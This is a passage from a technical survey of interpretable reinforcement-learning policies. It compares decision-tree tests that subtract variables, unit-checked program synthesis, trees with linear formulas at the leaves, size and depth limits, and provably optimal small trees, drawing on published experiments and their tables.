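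Predicting a single action is easy in both versions. The first takes one subtraction, and the second takes three comparisons with no arithmetic. The strategy is much easier to explain from the first, because a reader of the second has to notice that the thresholds for the ball and the paddle rise together. The first is also easier to edit, since a programmer can keep the paddle one unit below the ball by changing the 0 to a 1, while the second needs four new constants.

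Oblique tests lose this advantage when the true boundary is parallel to an axis, and each added variable makes them harder to read. In a long weighted sum, like those in the ProRL conditions, the value at which one variable changes the decision depends on all the others.

The same trade-off applies to the actions in a tree's leaves, which are the ends of its branches. In an ordinary decision tree, each leaf holds a fixed action. When the action is a number, such as a steering angle, a leaf can instead hold a linear formula like `steer = -0.3*offset`, where `offset` is the car's distance from the middle of the lane. A tree with fixed actions would need another staircase to approximate this formula, and the steering would jump at every step.

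### INTERPRETER: subtracting one variable from another

*Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues, 2024) presents INTERPRETER, a method that distills a neural network into a decision tree in which each test uses either one variable or the difference between two. The weights in a difference are always 1 and −1, so the reader doesn't have to multiply. INTERPRETER then prints the tree as nested `if` statements in Python and merges some redundant branches.

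The method needs only a small change to CART, a standard algorithm for growing decision trees. CART treats the recorded states as a table with one column per variable and repeatedly picks the column and threshold that best separate the network's actions. INTERPRETER adds a column for the difference between each pair of variables and lets CART choose among all the columns.

The number of pairs grows roughly with the square of the number of variables. In Seaquest, an Atari game about a submarine, the state has 172 variables, mostly positions of objects on the screen, which form 14,706 pairs. INTERPRETER first discards variables that never change, which leaves 54 variables and 1,431 pairs. Without this step, the fitting ran out of memory on the games with the most variables.

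Kohler and colleagues capped the number of nodes in a tree, counting both tests and leaves, so a 16-node tree has about 7 tests and a 64-node tree about 31. Programs with 16 nodes could beat the networks they copied on simple control tasks and on three of eight Atari games (Asterix, Pong and Space Invaders). With 64 nodes, they matched or beat the networks on six of the eight. No program matched the network on Tennis, even with 64 nodes. On simulated robots, the programs did as well as the networks on HalfCheetah and Swimmer but could not control the two-legged Walker2d or the one-legged Hopper, which have to stay upright.

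To measure how much the differences contributed, the researchers also fitted ordinary axis-parallel trees. On the Atari games, none came close to the network's score, even with many nodes. The network and the copying procedure stayed the same, so this comparison isolates the effect on performance well. The axis-parallel trees probably did worse because good play depends on where objects are relative to each other and how far they have moved since the previous frame, and a subtraction supplies both. They might have done better if the designers had added distances and speeds to the list of variables.

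### What the practitioners rated

The evidence for INTERPRETER's readability comes partly from a survey of 19 machine-learning practitioners. They rated four Pong policies, each from a different method, on a scale of 0 to 10 for how well they could see which variables matter, how well they could follow the way the policy uses them, how far they trusted the policy, and how easily they could correct it. INTERPRETER received the highest ratings.

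The survey compares four complete methods whose policies differ in almost every respect: a set of polynomial equations with dozens of coefficients, a list of rules more than a page long, a set of nine weighted logical rules, and INTERPRETER's short Python program. Practitioners might have preferred INTERPRETER's program because it was short, because they knew Python, or because it used fewer numbers. None of the four policies was an axis-parallel tree, so the ratings can't show whether subtracting variables helps or hinders a reader. Even within INTERPRETER's program, three of the seven comparisons use a single variable and the other four combine variables.

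The ratings are also weak evidence of understanding. Participants were told on the form that they did "not have to carefully read" the policies, as long as they grasped the principle of each, and no question had a correct answer. A fairer test would compare two Python trees copied from the same network, one that uses differences between variables and one that doesn't. The experimenter would have to choose whether to match the trees on length or on score, because the tree without differences would probably play worse at the same length.

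Kohler and colleagues also edited three of their programs:

| Game | Edit | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Seaquest | Added a line at the top that sends the submarine up when it has a diver to save | Saved at least one diver in 98.5% of cases, up from 18.6% |
| Pong | Replaced the opponent's height with the ball's height in one test | Scored as well as before, and no longer failed when the opponent stood still |
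| Tennis | Joined two 32-node programs, one for each side of the net | Outperformed single programs with 32 and 64 nodes |

The Pong edit corrected a real flaw. The opponent's height normally follows the ball's so closely that the network had learned to rely on it, and the mistake carried over into the program, where a reader could find it. But the Seaquest and Pong edits involve single-variable tests, so they show little about oblique ones. Only the Tennis edit uses a difference, `player.y - enemy.y > 0`, to check which side each player is on. The researchers who built the method also made the edits, so it is unclear how easily others would have found them.

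As a proxy for readability, the researchers measured how quickly a computer runs each policy. Decision trees written as Python programs took 79 microseconds per action on average, and the neural networks took 466. The same trees took 236 microseconds in a standard software library. Both versions perform the same tests, so the threefold gap comes from the software, not from how hard the policy is to understand.

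### Nitrogen minus days

Kohler and colleagues argue that differences between variables don't make a program harder to read, because people can understand them, for example as distances along one axis. `Player.y - Ball.y` is a vertical distance, but some differences in their own programs have no such meaning. One test in the Seaquest program subtracts a submarine's previous horizontal position from a shark's vertical position.

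The clearest example is a program for fertilizing maize in a crop simulator. INTERPRETER copied it from a human expert's rule, which applies 27 units of fertilizer after 39 days, 35 units after 45 days and 54 units after 80 days. The program's actions match the expert's exactly, but its main test, `nitrogen - days_planting < -17.50`, subtracts a number of days from an amount of nitrogen. Other tests subtract the plants' biomass, the grain weight or the growth stage from the nitrogen.

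The test makes sense only as a numerical trick. Suppose that `nitrogen` is the total applied so far. Before the first dose, a second test with a threshold of −39.50 decides when to act, and after that the threshold of −17.50 does:

| Nitrogen applied so far | Threshold for the difference | First day below it | Next dose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −39.50 | 40 (0 − 40 = −40) | 27 |
| 27 | −17.50 | 45 (27 − 45 = −18) | 35 |
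| 62 | −17.50 | 80 (62 − 80 = −18) | 54 |

Each of these days is within one day of the expert's schedule. The threshold −17.50 works for both later doses only because 45 − 27 and 80 − 62 both happen to be 18. There is no agricultural reason for nitrogen to lag the day count by 17.5.

Editing the program could also cause unintended changes. If a programmer raises the first dose from 27 to 30 units, the second moves from day 45 to day 48 and the third from day 80 to day 83, even though the programmer has not edited any line about timing. Switching from kilograms to pounds is also a problem. In a single-variable test, the programmer only has to convert the threshold. A test that uses the difference between kilograms and days can't be converted this way, because the nitrogen would need a coefficient of about 0.45, and INTERPRETER allows only 1 and −1.

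According to Kohler and colleagues, an agricultural expert confirmed that the program's most influential variables are the right ones. But a program can still combine the right variables in a way that no agronomist would.

### Rejecting sums whose units don't match

Physicists and engineers check a formula by confirming that it adds, subtracts or compares only quantities with the same kind of unit. *Robot Action Selection Learning via Layered Dimension Informed Program Synthesis* (Holtz, Guha and Biswas, 2020) builds this check into the search for robot programs.

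Their method, LDIPS, labels each variable with the powers of length, time and mass in its unit. A distance is [1, 0, 0] and a speed is [1, −1, 0], because a speed is a length divided by a time. Addition, subtraction and comparison require identical labels. Multiplying two quantities adds their labels, and dividing them subtracts the divisor's label, so a speed times a duration gives [1, 0, 0], a distance.

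LDIPS starts from a few demonstrations of when a robot should switch from one action to another. For each kind of switch, it lists possible expressions up to a fixed complexity, leaving out those whose units don't match. A constraint solver then looks for thresholds that make the resulting condition agree with every demonstration. If it finds none, the search tries another expression. The following program for a soccer robot came from nine demonstrations and a partly written program that contained the first distance and speed:

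```
if last action was Kick or (|p_robot - p_ball| < 150
                            and |v_robot - v_ball| < 100):
    Kick
else if |v_ball| > 100:
    Intercept
else:
    Go to ball
```

Here `p` is a position, `v` is a velocity, and the vertical bars give the length of what they enclose. The first condition combines the positions of two objects in two dimensions, which is more complicated than a weighted sum, but a reader can read it as "the robot is close to the ball". The unit check also gives each threshold a meaning, since 150 must be a distance and 100 a speed.

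Holtz and colleagues measured the effect of the check by switching it on and off. They also switched off a second filter, which drops an expression if it gives the same values as an earlier one on all the demonstrations. The three tasks were attacking in robot soccer, deflecting a pass in robot soccer and overtaking slower traffic in a car:

| Filters in use | Expressions considered (attack / deflect / overtake) | Success rate, % (attack / deflect / overtake) |
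|---|---|---|
| Units and duplicates | 175 / 174 / 345 | 87 / 81 / 74 |
| Units only | 696 / 696 / 1,230 | 87 / 81 / 74 |
| Duplicates only | 4,971 / 5,013 / 366 | 78 / 76 / 60 |
| Neither | 14,184 / 14,232 / 7,528 | no program found |

By itself, the unit check reduced the number of expressions about twentyfold for soccer and sixfold for driving. It also improved the programs. In the overtaking task, adding the unit check to the duplicate filter barely shortened the search, from 366 expressions to 345, but success rose from 60% to 74%. Perhaps some expressions with mismatched units fitted the few demonstrations by accident and then failed in new situations. The synthesized programs came fairly close to those people wrote for the same tasks, which succeeded in 89%, 86% and 81% of attempts.

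Known units also help when a robot's surroundings change. The attacking program's success rate fell from 87% in simulation to 50% on a real robot. Software then raised it to 64% by adjusting only the thresholds, using ten demonstrations. The deflecting program's success rate fell from 81% to 52%, and the same process raised it to 72%. A person could in principle make the same kind of adjustment, because one can measure a distance threshold on the field. Holtz and colleagues did not test whether people could read or edit the programs.

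A unit check would reject the fertilizer program's main test, so the search would have to express the same decision another way, such as `days_planting >= 45 and nitrogen < 62`. This version contains two simple tests and shows the timing directly. But the check would still accept nitrogen minus biomass, since both are masses, and a shark's height minus a submarine's horizontal position, since both are lengths. LDIPS largely avoids mixing heights with horizontal positions by treating each position as a single vector, so subtracting two positions always subtracts horizontal from horizontal.

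Units are harder to check in weighted sums. The PID controllers of the previous section add an error to its rate of change, which is valid because the constant in front of each term converts its unit. But if the search can give any unit to any constant, it can also make nitrogen minus days pass the check by giving the days a weight of "one kilogram per day". Designers who want both weighted sums and a useful check therefore have to decide in advance which conversions make sense.

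### Simple tests with short formulas at the leaves

Paleja, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretable Reinforcement Learning for Robotics and Continuous Control*, kept every test axis-parallel and moved the combining of variables to the leaves. In their Interpretable Continuous Control Trees (ICCTs), each leaf holds a linear formula, and the designer sets how many variables it may use. In a tree for the landing game Lunar Lander, the limit is one. If the left leg is off the ground, the horizontal velocity is above −0.07 and the angular velocity is above 0, the spacecraft follows these formulas:

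```
main engine  = 2.1*angle + 0.2
side engines = 9.8*angle - 0.5
```

The reader can see that the side engines respond much more strongly to a tilt than the main engine does.

ICCTs learn directly from reward instead of copying a network. They are trained by gradient descent, which makes many small changes to the numbers in a policy and needs to calculate how each change affects the result. It can't do this for a sudden choice, such as dropping a variable, so each test in an ICCT starts with a weight for every variable. To pick an action, the tree keeps only the weight with the largest absolute value in each test and treats the rest as zero. Training updates the weights using a smooth approximation of that choice, so a discarded variable can still gain weight and return later.

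Paleja and colleagues give an example with two variables, whose values are 2 and 3 and whose weights are 2 and 1. The tree keeps the first variable, multiplies it by its weight, and subtracts a constant of 1. The result, 2 × 2 − 1 = 3, is above zero, so the tree takes the left branch. After training, the test simplifies to "first variable > 0.5". The leaves work similarly, with their own selection weights. If the designer allows two variables, the formula uses the two with the largest selection weights.

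Making these cuts during training works much better than making them afterwards. An older procedure trained trees whose tests used all the variables, then simplified the tests. In Lunar Lander, one such tree with full formulas at its leaves scored 289.0 before its tests were simplified and −126.6 after. An ICCT with the same kind of leaves scored 300.5.

The next table gives the average return at each limit. The last four tasks involve driving. In one, the goal is to stay in a lane, and in the other three, it is to smooth the flow of traffic around the car.

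| Variables per leaf formula | Inverted Pendulum | Lunar Lander | Lane-Keeping | Single-Lane Ring | Multi-Lane Ring | Figure-8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (fixed action) | 984.0 | 192.4 | 374.2 | 120.5 | 1,271.7 | 1,003.8 |
| 1 | 1,000.0 | 190.1 | 437.6 | 121.6 | 1,269.6 | 1,072.4 |
| 2 | 1,000.0 | 258.4 | 458.5 | 121.9 | 1,280.4 | 1,088.6 |
| 3 | 1,000.0 | 275.8 | 448.8 | 120.8 | 1,280.8 | 1,048.7 |
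| All, with a penalty on large weights | 1,000.0 | 265.2 | 465.5 | 121.5 | 1,275.3 | 993.2 |
| All | 1,000.0 | 300.5 | 476.6 | 120.7 | 1,248.6 | 994.1 |
| *Variables available* | *4* | *8* | *12* | *44* | *66* | *28* |
| *Large neural network* | *1,000.0* | *298.5* | *478.2* | *121.7* | *1,011.9* | *1,104.3* |

Full formulas had the highest returns in Lunar Lander and Lane-Keeping. In the three traffic tasks, formulas with two variables did at least as well as formulas with 28 or more, although the differences on the Single-Lane Ring are tiny. Long formulas may be harder to train when most of the variables are irrelevant. Two variables look like a good starting point for a designer. In Lunar Lander, where a return of 200 counts as a successful landing, the average return was below 200 with one variable and well above it with two.

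Penalizing large weights, a common way to simplify formulas, doesn't help the reader much here. It shrinks the weights without making them exactly zero, so every variable stays in the formula.

In Inverted Pendulum, a pole-balancing task, programs could be shorter when each formula combined more variables. The tree with fixed actions had 32 leaves, which means 31 tests and 32 constants to read. With one variable per formula, 8 leaves were enough for a perfect score. With two variables, 4 were enough, and with three, 2. The 2-leaf tree has only one test and two formulas, but its reader has to think about three variables at once.

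On a simulation of the I-94 highway in Michigan, the researchers compared one and two variables in trees of the same size, over ten trial drives each:

| Leaves | Variables per formula | Return | Unsafe lane changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 878.72 | 14 |
| 2 | 2 | 899.65 | 7 |
| 4 | 1 | 858.62 | 30 |
| 4 | 2 | 910.93 | 0 |
| 8 | 1 | 871.80 | 9 |

Adding a second variable improved both measures, while adding leaves to the one-variable trees did not raise the return. Ten drives are too few to place much weight on the exact counts, but the result suggests that making a formula slightly longer can help more than making the tree larger.

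### Working out an ICCT by hand

Paleja and colleagues also tested ICCTs with 34 people in an online survey. Each participant saw a policy as a tree, as a paragraph of text describing the same kind of tree, and as a neural network. For each form, participants calculated the policy's output for three inputs. Each output had two parts, an acceleration and a lane change, so the score was out of six. The survey also recorded how long participants took and their answers to a 13-item questionnaire about interpretability. Only some participants saw a picture of the traffic. The policies came from either the Multi-Lane Ring or the I-94 highway.

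Participants calculated the tree's outputs more accurately than the network's (p < .05). They were faster with the tree and the paragraph than with the network, and rated both as more interpretable (p < .001 in each case). The tree and the paragraph did not differ significantly on any measure. Participants were most accurate and fastest on their first attempt, perhaps because they grew tired or because the first question was easier. The traffic picture did not make a policy easier to interpret.

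This is direct evidence about synthesized control programs, and it measures accuracy as well as opinion. But the comparison is with a neural network, which almost anyone would find tedious to calculate by hand. Nobody compared trees with one variable per formula to trees with two or three. Paleja and colleagues rank their trees as less interpretable when the formulas contain more variables, but acknowledge that the relationship between formula length, tree depth and interpretability is unclear.

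### Points off for each operation

*Learning a Formula of Interpretability to Learn Interpretable Formulas* (Virgolin, De Lorenzo and colleagues, 2020) provides some indirect evidence about formula length. It reports an online survey about 1,000 randomly generated mathematical expressions, which drew 334 responses with eight answers each. Half the questions asked for an expression's output, as a number or a graph. The others asked how the expression behaves as one variable changes, for example whether it can become negative. Each question had four possible answers, and respondents also stated how confident they were.

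The researchers grouped expressions of similar structure and scored each group by multiplying the share of correct answers by the average confidence. They then fitted a linear formula to the 73 groups that had enough answers:

score = 79.1 − 0.2·(size) − 0.5·(operations) − 3.4·(non-arithmetic operations) − 4.5·(nested non-arithmetic operations)

Size counts every variable, constant and operation. Non-arithmetic operations include sines and square roots, and the last term applies when one of them acts directly on the result of another. Applied to pieces of a control program, the formula gives these scores:

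| Expression | Score |
|---|---|
| `ball` | 78.9 |
| `ball - paddle` | 78.0 |
| `0.5*speed - 0.3*gap` | 76.2 |
| `sin(angle)` | 74.8 |
| `sqrt(sin(angle))` | 66.2 |
| A weighted sum of eight variables | 65.4 |

Each extra weighted variable lowers the score by 1.8 points, so going from one variable to two in an ICCT leaf should make it only slightly harder to read. A single sine lowers the score more than two extra variables do. If these results carry over to control programs, designers should worry less about adding a second or third variable to a sum than about allowing nested functions.

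The formula is too rough for fine comparisons, though. It accounts for only about half of the variation in the scores, and its average error of 26% is far larger than the gap between the scores for a single variable and a difference. The expressions had at most four different variables, so the score for eight variables is an extrapolation. Virgolin and colleagues asked about isolated expressions, while the reader of a control program must combine many tests and formulas.

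The variables in the survey had no meaning, which matters more for control programs than for abstract mathematics. Square roots lower an expression's score even when they calculate something as familiar as the distance to a ball. Because the formula scores only structure, `nitrogen - days_planting` gets the same score as `ball - paddle`. A search could first reject expressions with mismatched units and then use a similar formula to choose among the rest, but researchers would need to fit that formula to answers from people reading control programs.

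## Limiting program length and tree depth

A program made entirely of simple tests can still be too long to read. Designers therefore often limit the number of nodes in a tree, lines in a program or symbols in a formula. A computer can count any of these, so a limit is easy to impose. It is harder to know which count matters to a reader and how much return is lost by making the program smaller.

### Caps, penalties and Pareto fronts

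A hard cap rejects every program above a fixed size, and the search looks for the program with the highest return among the rest. Examples are ProRL's depth limit of 4 and INTERPRETER's limits of 16 and 64 nodes. Caps are easy to explain, but a cap of 20 nodes rejects a 21-node program even if it performs much better than any smaller one.

A penalty instead makes size part of the objective:

score = return − λ · size

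Here λ (lambda) is the return that each extra node has to earn. Suppose that program A has 10 nodes and a return of 90, while program B has 30 nodes and a return of 100:

| λ | Score of A | Score of B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 90 − 2 = 88 | 100 − 6 = 94 | B |
| 1 | 90 − 10 = 80 | 100 − 30 = 70 | A |

The choice changes at λ = 0.5, because B has 20 extra nodes and scores 10 extra points. A designer usually has to set λ before seeing such figures, and a value that suits one task may not suit another with a different reward scale.

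A penalty can also make a sensible compromise impossible to select. Suppose program C has 20 nodes and a return of 93. B scores higher than C whenever λ is below 0.7, and A scores higher whenever λ is above 0.3, so no value of λ selects C, although a cap of 20 nodes would.

All three programs are on the Pareto front, the set of programs that cannot be improved on one measure without getting worse on the other. Some searches return the whole front so that a person can see the trade-offs before choosing. *Interpretable Policies for Reinforcement Learning by Genetic Programming* (Hein, Udluft and Runkler, 2017) evolves a population of formulas by recombining and altering the best ones, then returns the best formula found at each level of complexity. Each variable, constant, addition, subtraction or multiplication adds 1 to a formula's complexity, each division adds 2, each logical "and" or "or"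 adds 4, and each `if` adds 5.

These weights come from Eureqa, a commercial program for finding formulas, not from tests with readers. Hein and colleagues point out that domain experts can set their own. An expert who finds branches easier to read than algebra would presumably lower the weight of an `if`, which would change the front.

Sometimes the choice of complexity limit is obvious. *A Genetic Fuzzy System for Interpretable and Parsimonious Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2023) reports 30 runs on MountainCar. Many of the policies had the minimum complexity of 2 and a return of −200, meaning the car never reached the flag. Return improved as complexity increased to 5, but not beyond that. The best policy with a complexity of 5 scored −96.17, compared with −96 for an approximately optimal policy.

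Picking the program with the best results from a large set also favours programs that were lucky in testing. Kohler and colleagues guarded against this by running their selected policies for another 100 episodes and reporting those results.

### Total size and the path to one action

Two trees of the same size can take very different amounts of work to trace. Suppose both have seven tests and eight leaves:

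| Shape | Tests in the whole tree | Fewest tests for one action | Most tests for one action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep and narrow | 7 | 1 | 7 |
| Shallow and bushy | 7 | 3 | 3 |

The narrow tree is a list of exceptions, such as "if the battery is low, dock; otherwise, if the bumper is pressed, reverse; otherwise…". If each test decides the action for half of the remaining states, a reader needs about two tests on average, fewer than in the bushy tree. If nearly all states reach the bottom, the average is close to seven. A depth cap of 3 rejects the narrow tree, while a cap on nodes either accepts both trees or rejects both.

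*Small Decision Trees for MDPs with Deductive Synthesis* (Andriushchenko, Češka and colleagues, 2025) reports a case where the shallower of two trees has more tests. For one benchmark with 212,000 states, two tools each produced a tree with the best possible return. One tree has a depth of 7 and 12 tests, and the other has a depth of 4 and 14 tests. A designer who capped the depth at 4 would get the tree with more tests to read.

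### Timing 40,000 policies

Kohler and colleagues used proxies to measure both kinds of effort on about 40,000 policies distilled from neural networks. Roughly 35,000 were for simple control tasks, 5,000 for simulated robots and 400 for Atari games. The policies were linear formulas, axis-parallel trees, oblique trees and small neural networks, and each kind of tree and network came in several sizes.

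The researchers rewrote the policies as plain, step-by-step Python, like the MountainCar listing shown earlier, and then measured each program's size in bytes and its step time, the time a computer takes to choose one action. They used step time to estimate the work of tracing a single decision, and size to estimate the work of reading the whole policy. Without the rewriting, policies of the same kind got nearly the same measurements even when they had very different numbers of parameters.

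The two proxies, running time and text length, can rank a tree and a network in opposite orders. In LunarLander, which has eight state variables and four actions, a balanced tree with 127 tests evaluates only seven of them to choose an action, but its text includes all 127 tests and 128 leaves. A network with two hidden layers of four nodes each is slower to run because it needs 8 × 4 + 4 × 4 + 4 × 4 = 64 multiplications for every action, but its text is shorter because it is mostly 12 weighted sums.

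Step time seems the better guide to human effort in this example, since most people would rather make seven comparisons than 64 multiplications. Byte size is a more doubtful guide, because a person can read 12 sums quickly and still have no idea what the network does when each later sum mixes the results of all the sums in the previous layer. Byte size also penalizes longer, more informative variable names.

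Performance varied with the task:

- On LunarLander, policies could become more readable by these proxies, up to a point, without losing return. A small network offered the best trade-off, not a tree.
- On Pong, only policies above a certain level of readability, as measured by the proxies, solved the game. The best trade-off came from a tree.
- On Seaquest, which has 180 state variables in this version, no policy reached the 2,000 points that counted as solving the game.

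The Pong and Seaquest results rest on far fewer policies than the LunarLander result, but they fit a wider pattern. In a model trained to predict step time from features of the task, the number of state variables accounted for 81% of the total importance. For byte size, the figure was 36%, still the largest share. A limit that works for a task with eight variables may therefore be far too tight for one with 180.

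### Evidence from readers

No people took part in this study. Kohler and colleagues argue for their proxies by comparing them with earlier user studies. According to their summary, people in those studies found decision trees easier to understand than models made of equations, and rated models of the same kind differently when they had different numbers of parameters. This evidence is indirect and largely about classifiers. It only partly supports the proxies, because step time ranks trees above networks, while byte size sometimes ranks them below.

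The experiments described earlier, in which people read control programs, did not vary program size. The formula that Virgolin and colleagues fitted to their survey gives size only a small weight, but the expressions in that survey were much shorter than a typical program.

The two trees from the 212,000-state benchmark control the same system equally well, so they would be useful in an experiment. An experimenter could check whether the shallower tree helps people predict single actions and whether the tree with fewer tests helps them explain the strategy.

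### The best possible tree at each depth

A small tree may perform badly because of the size limit or because the search missed a better tree of the same size. In *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes*, Vos and Verwer (2023) separated these causes on small tasks by computing the best possible tree at a given depth.

Their method, OMDT, needs a complete description of the task, including every state, every action, the probability of each next state and the rewards. It turns the search for a tree into an optimization problem for a standard solver, which maximizes

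Σ x(s, a) · r(s, a)

over all states s and actions a. Here r(s, a) is the expected reward for taking action a in state s, and x(s, a) is how often the policy does so, with later visits counting for less. Some constraints keep these frequencies consistent, so that the policy leaves each state as often as it starts or arrives there, after discounting. Others describe the tree. Each test compares one variable with one threshold, each leaf has one action, and x(s, a) must be zero unless state s leads to a leaf with action a.

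The solver keeps the best tree found so far and an upper limit on the return of any tree of that depth. Once the best tree's return is within 0.01% of that limit, the solver has in effect proved that no better tree of that depth exists.

Vos and Verwer gave the solver up to two hours per run on each of 13 tasks. In the next table, a random policy scores 0 and the best policy of any size scores 1. An asterisk marks a score the solver could not prove optimal at that depth.

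| Task | Depth 1 | Depth 2 | Depth 3 | Depth 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3D navigation | 0.00 | 0.06 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Blackjack | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Frozen Lake, 4 × 4 | 0.19 | 0.67 | 0.96 | 1.00 |
| Frozen Lake, 8 × 8 | 0.74 | 0.93 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| Frozen Lake, 12 × 12 | 0.06 | 0.34 | 0.68* | 0.81* |
| Inventory management | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Computer network 1 | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.92* | 0.91* |
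| Computer network 2 | 0.27 | 0.55* | 0.57* | 0.67* |
| Tree-shaped computer network | −0.03 | 0.37 | 0.71* | 0.86* |
| Tic-tac-toe against a random player | −0.06 | 0.61* | 0.43* | 0.68* |
| Tiger chasing an antelope | −0.36 | 0.19* | 0.50* | 0.64* |
| Traffic lights | 0.50 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| XOR | 0.15 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The effect of a depth limit on performance varies widely between tasks. In blackjack, one test is almost enough. In 3D navigation, where a robot crosses a 5 × 5 × 5 grid and may disappear at each step, trees with two levels of tests perform very poorly, while trees with three perform perfectly. A designer who tried only depths 1 and 2 might wrongly conclude that decision trees don't suit the task. A tree of depth 1 can score below zero because it can choose between only two actions, whereas a random policy uses all of them.

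The scores with asterisks may understate what a tree can do. In tic-tac-toe, the score falls from 0.61 at depth 2 to 0.43 at depth 3. Any policy that fits in a tree of depth 2 also fits in one of depth 3, so the drop must come from the search. VIPER, the distillation method, found a tree of depth 3 that scored 0.80.

Computing time limits this approach. The solver took two seconds on the smallest Frozen Lake at depth 3 but could not finish tic-tac-toe, which has 2,424 states, in two hours. *SPOT* (2025) addresses this problem with a more efficient branch-and-bound search, a technique that discards whole groups of candidates once it shows that none of them is the best.

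### When copying wastes a small tree

Distillation can make a depth limit seem to reduce performance more than it does. In Frozen Lake, a player must cross slippery ice to a goal without falling into holes. On the 12 × 12 map, VIPER's tree of depth 3 scored 0.19, even though VIPER had an optimal policy to copy, while OMDT's tree of the same depth scored 0.68. Relative to the optimum, VIPER's tree lost 0.81 and OMDT's lost 0.32, so at least 0.49 of VIPER's loss came from its method rather than the depth limit.

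Vos and Verwer attributed the problem to wasted leaves. The optimal policy often passes through the right-hand part of the map, so VIPER used some of its eight leaves to copy the policy's actions there. But the rest of the tree was too crude to get the player to that area, and too few leaves remained to avoid the holes on the left. OMDT used its leaves in places that its own policy visits.

The XOR task exposes another weakness of picking tests one at a time, as VIPER does. The correct action depends on whether two variables match (both high or both low) or differ. Neither variable is much use by itself, so the method has no good basis for choosing the first test. At depth 2, VIPER scored 0.13 and OMDT scored 1.00.

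A teacher may also make arbitrary choices that take a large tree to reproduce. Many tasks have several optimal policies, and some of these policies need far larger trees than others. In one experiment, Andriushchenko and colleagues found an optimal policy that fits in a tree of depth 2, while the optimal policy computed by a standard tool did not fit even in a tree of depth 5.

### A small loss for a much smaller tree

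Andriushchenko and colleagues' method, dtPaynt, also looks for the best tree up to a given depth but can handle larger tasks. It starts with a set of candidate trees and computes the best policy that uses only the choices available in that set, ignoring whether the policy fits in a single tree. If even this policy is no better than the best tree found so far, dtPaynt discards the set. Otherwise, a constraint solver checks whether one of the trees can represent the policy. If so, dtPaynt saves that tree; if not, it splits the set in two and repeats the process on each part.

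Limiting a tree's depth can make its policy take more steps. In one example, a robot moves through a maze towards an exit, and each move has a 10% chance of taking it to an unintended neighbouring cell. The best policy takes 12.8 steps on average and needs a tree of depth 4. The best tree of depth 2 takes 13.3 steps, only about 4% more.

Depth limits can simplify a program's text while making its strategy harder to explain. In one cell, the smaller tree sends the robot into a wall. The robot usually stays in that cell until a random slip carries it to the cell above. A reader can predict this action from the tree, but has to know about the slips to explain why it works.

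The next table compares dtPaynt's trees with larger ones that copy an optimal policy exactly. Return is on the same scale as in the previous table.

| Benchmark | States | Tests in the exact copy | Tests in the smaller tree | Return of the smaller tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| firewire-t-3-600 | 1.1 million | 12 | 8 | 0.85 |
| pacman-30 | 853,000 | 144 | 6 | 0.76 |
| consensus | 6,161 | about 380 | 10 | 0.93 |
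| consensus-Q4 | 23,000 | 841 | 452 | 0.99 |
| csma-Q4 | 1.5 million | 236 | 22 | 0.99 |
| pnueli-zuck-5 | 308,000 | 1,258 | 0 | 1.00 |

Removing 214 tests lowered the return by about 1% on csma-Q4, while removing four lowered it by 15% on firewire-t-3-600. The number of tests in a tree is therefore a poor predictor of how many must be kept. For the two Q4 benchmarks, dtPaynt could not find a good small tree from scratch, so it started from the exact copy and replaced one branch at a time with a smaller one. The resulting tree for consensus-Q4 is still hard to read, with 452 tests and a depth of 16.

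The tree with no tests consists of a single action. It works because a rule outside the tree has the policy pick an available action at random whenever the chosen one is unavailable in the current state. This policy is optimal for the benchmark in the last row. A reader still needs to know which actions are available in each state, and cannot predict the random choices. As Andriushchenko and colleagues point out, a list of available actions usually exists elsewhere, but counting only the tree's nodes leaves out the work of consulting it.

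### Rules and equations for a balancing pole

In cart-pole balancing, a controller pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole upright. *Interpretable Control by Reinforcement Learning* (Hein, Limmer and Runkler, 2020) compares eight methods on this task, all using the same 10,000 recorded steps. Several of the methods first trained a neural network to predict how the cart and pole would move, then searched for a controller that did well on this learned model. The paper evaluates the controllers on both the learned model and the actual simulation. The table gives penalties, so lower is better.

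| Controller | Penalty on the learned model | Penalty on the actual simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Two fuzzy rules | 2.02 | 2.72 |
| Four or six fuzzy rules | 1.82 | 2.69 |
| Fuzzy rules with three of the four inputs | 2.31 | 3.30 |
| Short equation | 2.00 | 2.73 |
| Best equations of any complexity | 1.88 | 2.71 |
| Neural network | 1.83 | 2.83 |
| Hand-tuned PID controller | 2.03 | 3.04 |
| Planning each action on the learned model | 1.25 | 4.20 |

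Going from two rules to four or six reduced the penalty by 10% on the learned model but by only 1% on the actual simulation, so most of the apparent benefit of a larger controller came from fitting the model's errors. Planning on the model is an extreme case of this, with the lowest penalty on the learned model and the highest in the last column. Some rows show one controller and others show an average or median over several runs, so differences of a few hundredths mean little.

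Dropping an input reduced performance much more than dropping rules did. The two genetic programming searches, one for fuzzy rules and one for equations, produce Pareto fronts, but Hein and colleagues print only single controllers from them, so it is not clear how much performance is lost at each level of complexity.

"Two rules" also sounds simpler than it is. A fuzzy rule applies to a degree, depending on how close the state is to the rule's centre, and the controller averages the outputs of all the rules using those degrees as weights. Each rule has a centre and a width for each of the four inputs, plus an output. With one overall constant, two rules contain 19 numbers. The short equation performs about as well with three:

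force = 6.98·angle + 2·angular velocity + position + 0.94·velocity

(The 2 counts as one of the three, because position has no written constant.) An engineer could compare this short equation directly with a standard linear controller. The equation gives the angle 3.5 times the weight of the angular velocity, close to the standard controller's ratio of about 3.8.

The same method found an equation for a physical cart-pole with cheap, noisy sensors, using about 17,000 steps recorded while a person controlled the cart with a game pad:

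force = 25·angle − (angle 9 steps ago) / (0.65 + angular velocity 8 steps ago) + position 7 steps ago + velocity 1 step ago

With the weights that Hein and colleagues published in 2017, this equation has a complexity of 14, compared with 13 for the simulation's equation, but it is much harder to explain. There is no obvious reason to divide an old angle by a slightly more recent velocity, and a reader would have to check whether that velocity can reach −0.65, where the formula divides by zero. The equation did balance the real pole on the first attempt.

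### A pole that keeps swinging

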